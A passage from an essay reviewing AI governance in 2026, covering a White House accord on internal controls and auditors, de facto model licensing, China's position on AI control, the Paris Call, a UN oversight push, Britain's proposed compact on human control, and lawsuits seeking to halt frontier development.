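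On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page text asks Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company each to adopt four layers of control:

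- internal checks on what models can do and whether they are aligned
- a team that makes sure those checks work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that hears about problems and gets them fixed

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. But the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

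On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to set up their safety teams and hire auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have picked their auditors up to a month before the standards exist. Because the companies do the hiring, Karpf's comparison with Enron's auditor applies here too.

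The government has been much firmer about releases. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, an executive order created a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

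That description seems right, since a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will treat a request as an order. Yet the public can't read the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House called in the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

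Voters can't inspect the strongest federal control over frontier models. That control applies to releasing models, but much of the danger that worries Christiano and Amodei comes from models that companies train and use internally.

Congress could pass a stricter law after the election. Some members already want to, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). They would have to persuade Trump or override his veto with two-thirds majorities.

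### China

China's official position is that AI should develop quickly and stay under control, and that countries should agree on rules mainly through the UN. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun set this out on 15 September when a reporter asked about the American calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said China puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He also mentioned the new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which updates China's classification of AI risks and recommends countermeasures. He neither accepted a slowdown nor ruled one out.

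Xi had made a similar appeal in July, telling a conference in Shanghai that developing and governing AI should be a global effort, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026).

Beijing was much less diplomatic about Amodei's essay, which combined an appeal for cooperation with a request for tighter chip controls, including on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

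KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the analyst Lizzi Lee asking what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Chinese officials have an interest in raising this objection, but it is fair because a country that accepted both a slowdown and a chip embargo would be agreeing to stay behind.

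Chinese leaders may also mean something different by control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an essay published the day after Amodei's that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He was worried about foreign hackers and spies, and apparently about dissent. Chinese and British officials could therefore both sign a treaty to keep AI "controllable" while fearing quite different things.

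Official texts show what a government wants others to believe about its aims, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories are doing. Outside analysis partly supports these texts. In her introduction to an essay by Di in *China's AI Strategy*, the researcher Rebecca Arcesati wrote that China's leaders so far seemed to prefer putting AI to practical use over pursuing superintelligence.

The September summit produced one small agreement, in which the two governments promised to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds.

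### Britain, the Paris Call and the United Nations

Several other governments asked for more in November 2026, though none of them has the leverage over frontier developers that Washington and Beijing do.

On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts could still be useful, since Anthropic took months to discover some of its own incidents.

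Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Only governments can sign a treaty, and a year is a long time to wait for one if a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to addressing what people should never give up. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The principle of human control would rule out deliberately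 handing government to AI. It doesn't yet specify which models companies may not train, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

### The lawsuits

Four nonprofits have gone to court without waiting for any of these governments to act. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

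Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems, citing the year's hacking incidents and the executives' own warnings. They also say the threat has forced them to divert money and staff from other work, which matters because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves.

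The lawsuit hasn't changed anything for the companies yet. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that it seeks to prevent future development and that existing chatbots remain available. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence for past break-ins than for the risk of extinction. A judge could more easily order better containment of test systems than a freeze on a whole line of research, and an order against five American companies wouldn't apply to their Chinese competitors.

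State governments are asking for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That motion is still pending. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though no court had ordered it to.

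If the nonprofits won, one judge in San Francisco would halt a technology that affects the whole world, which is in some tension with their demand that the public have a say. They could answer that the judge would be applying a law passed by elected legislators, and that a freeze can be lifted.
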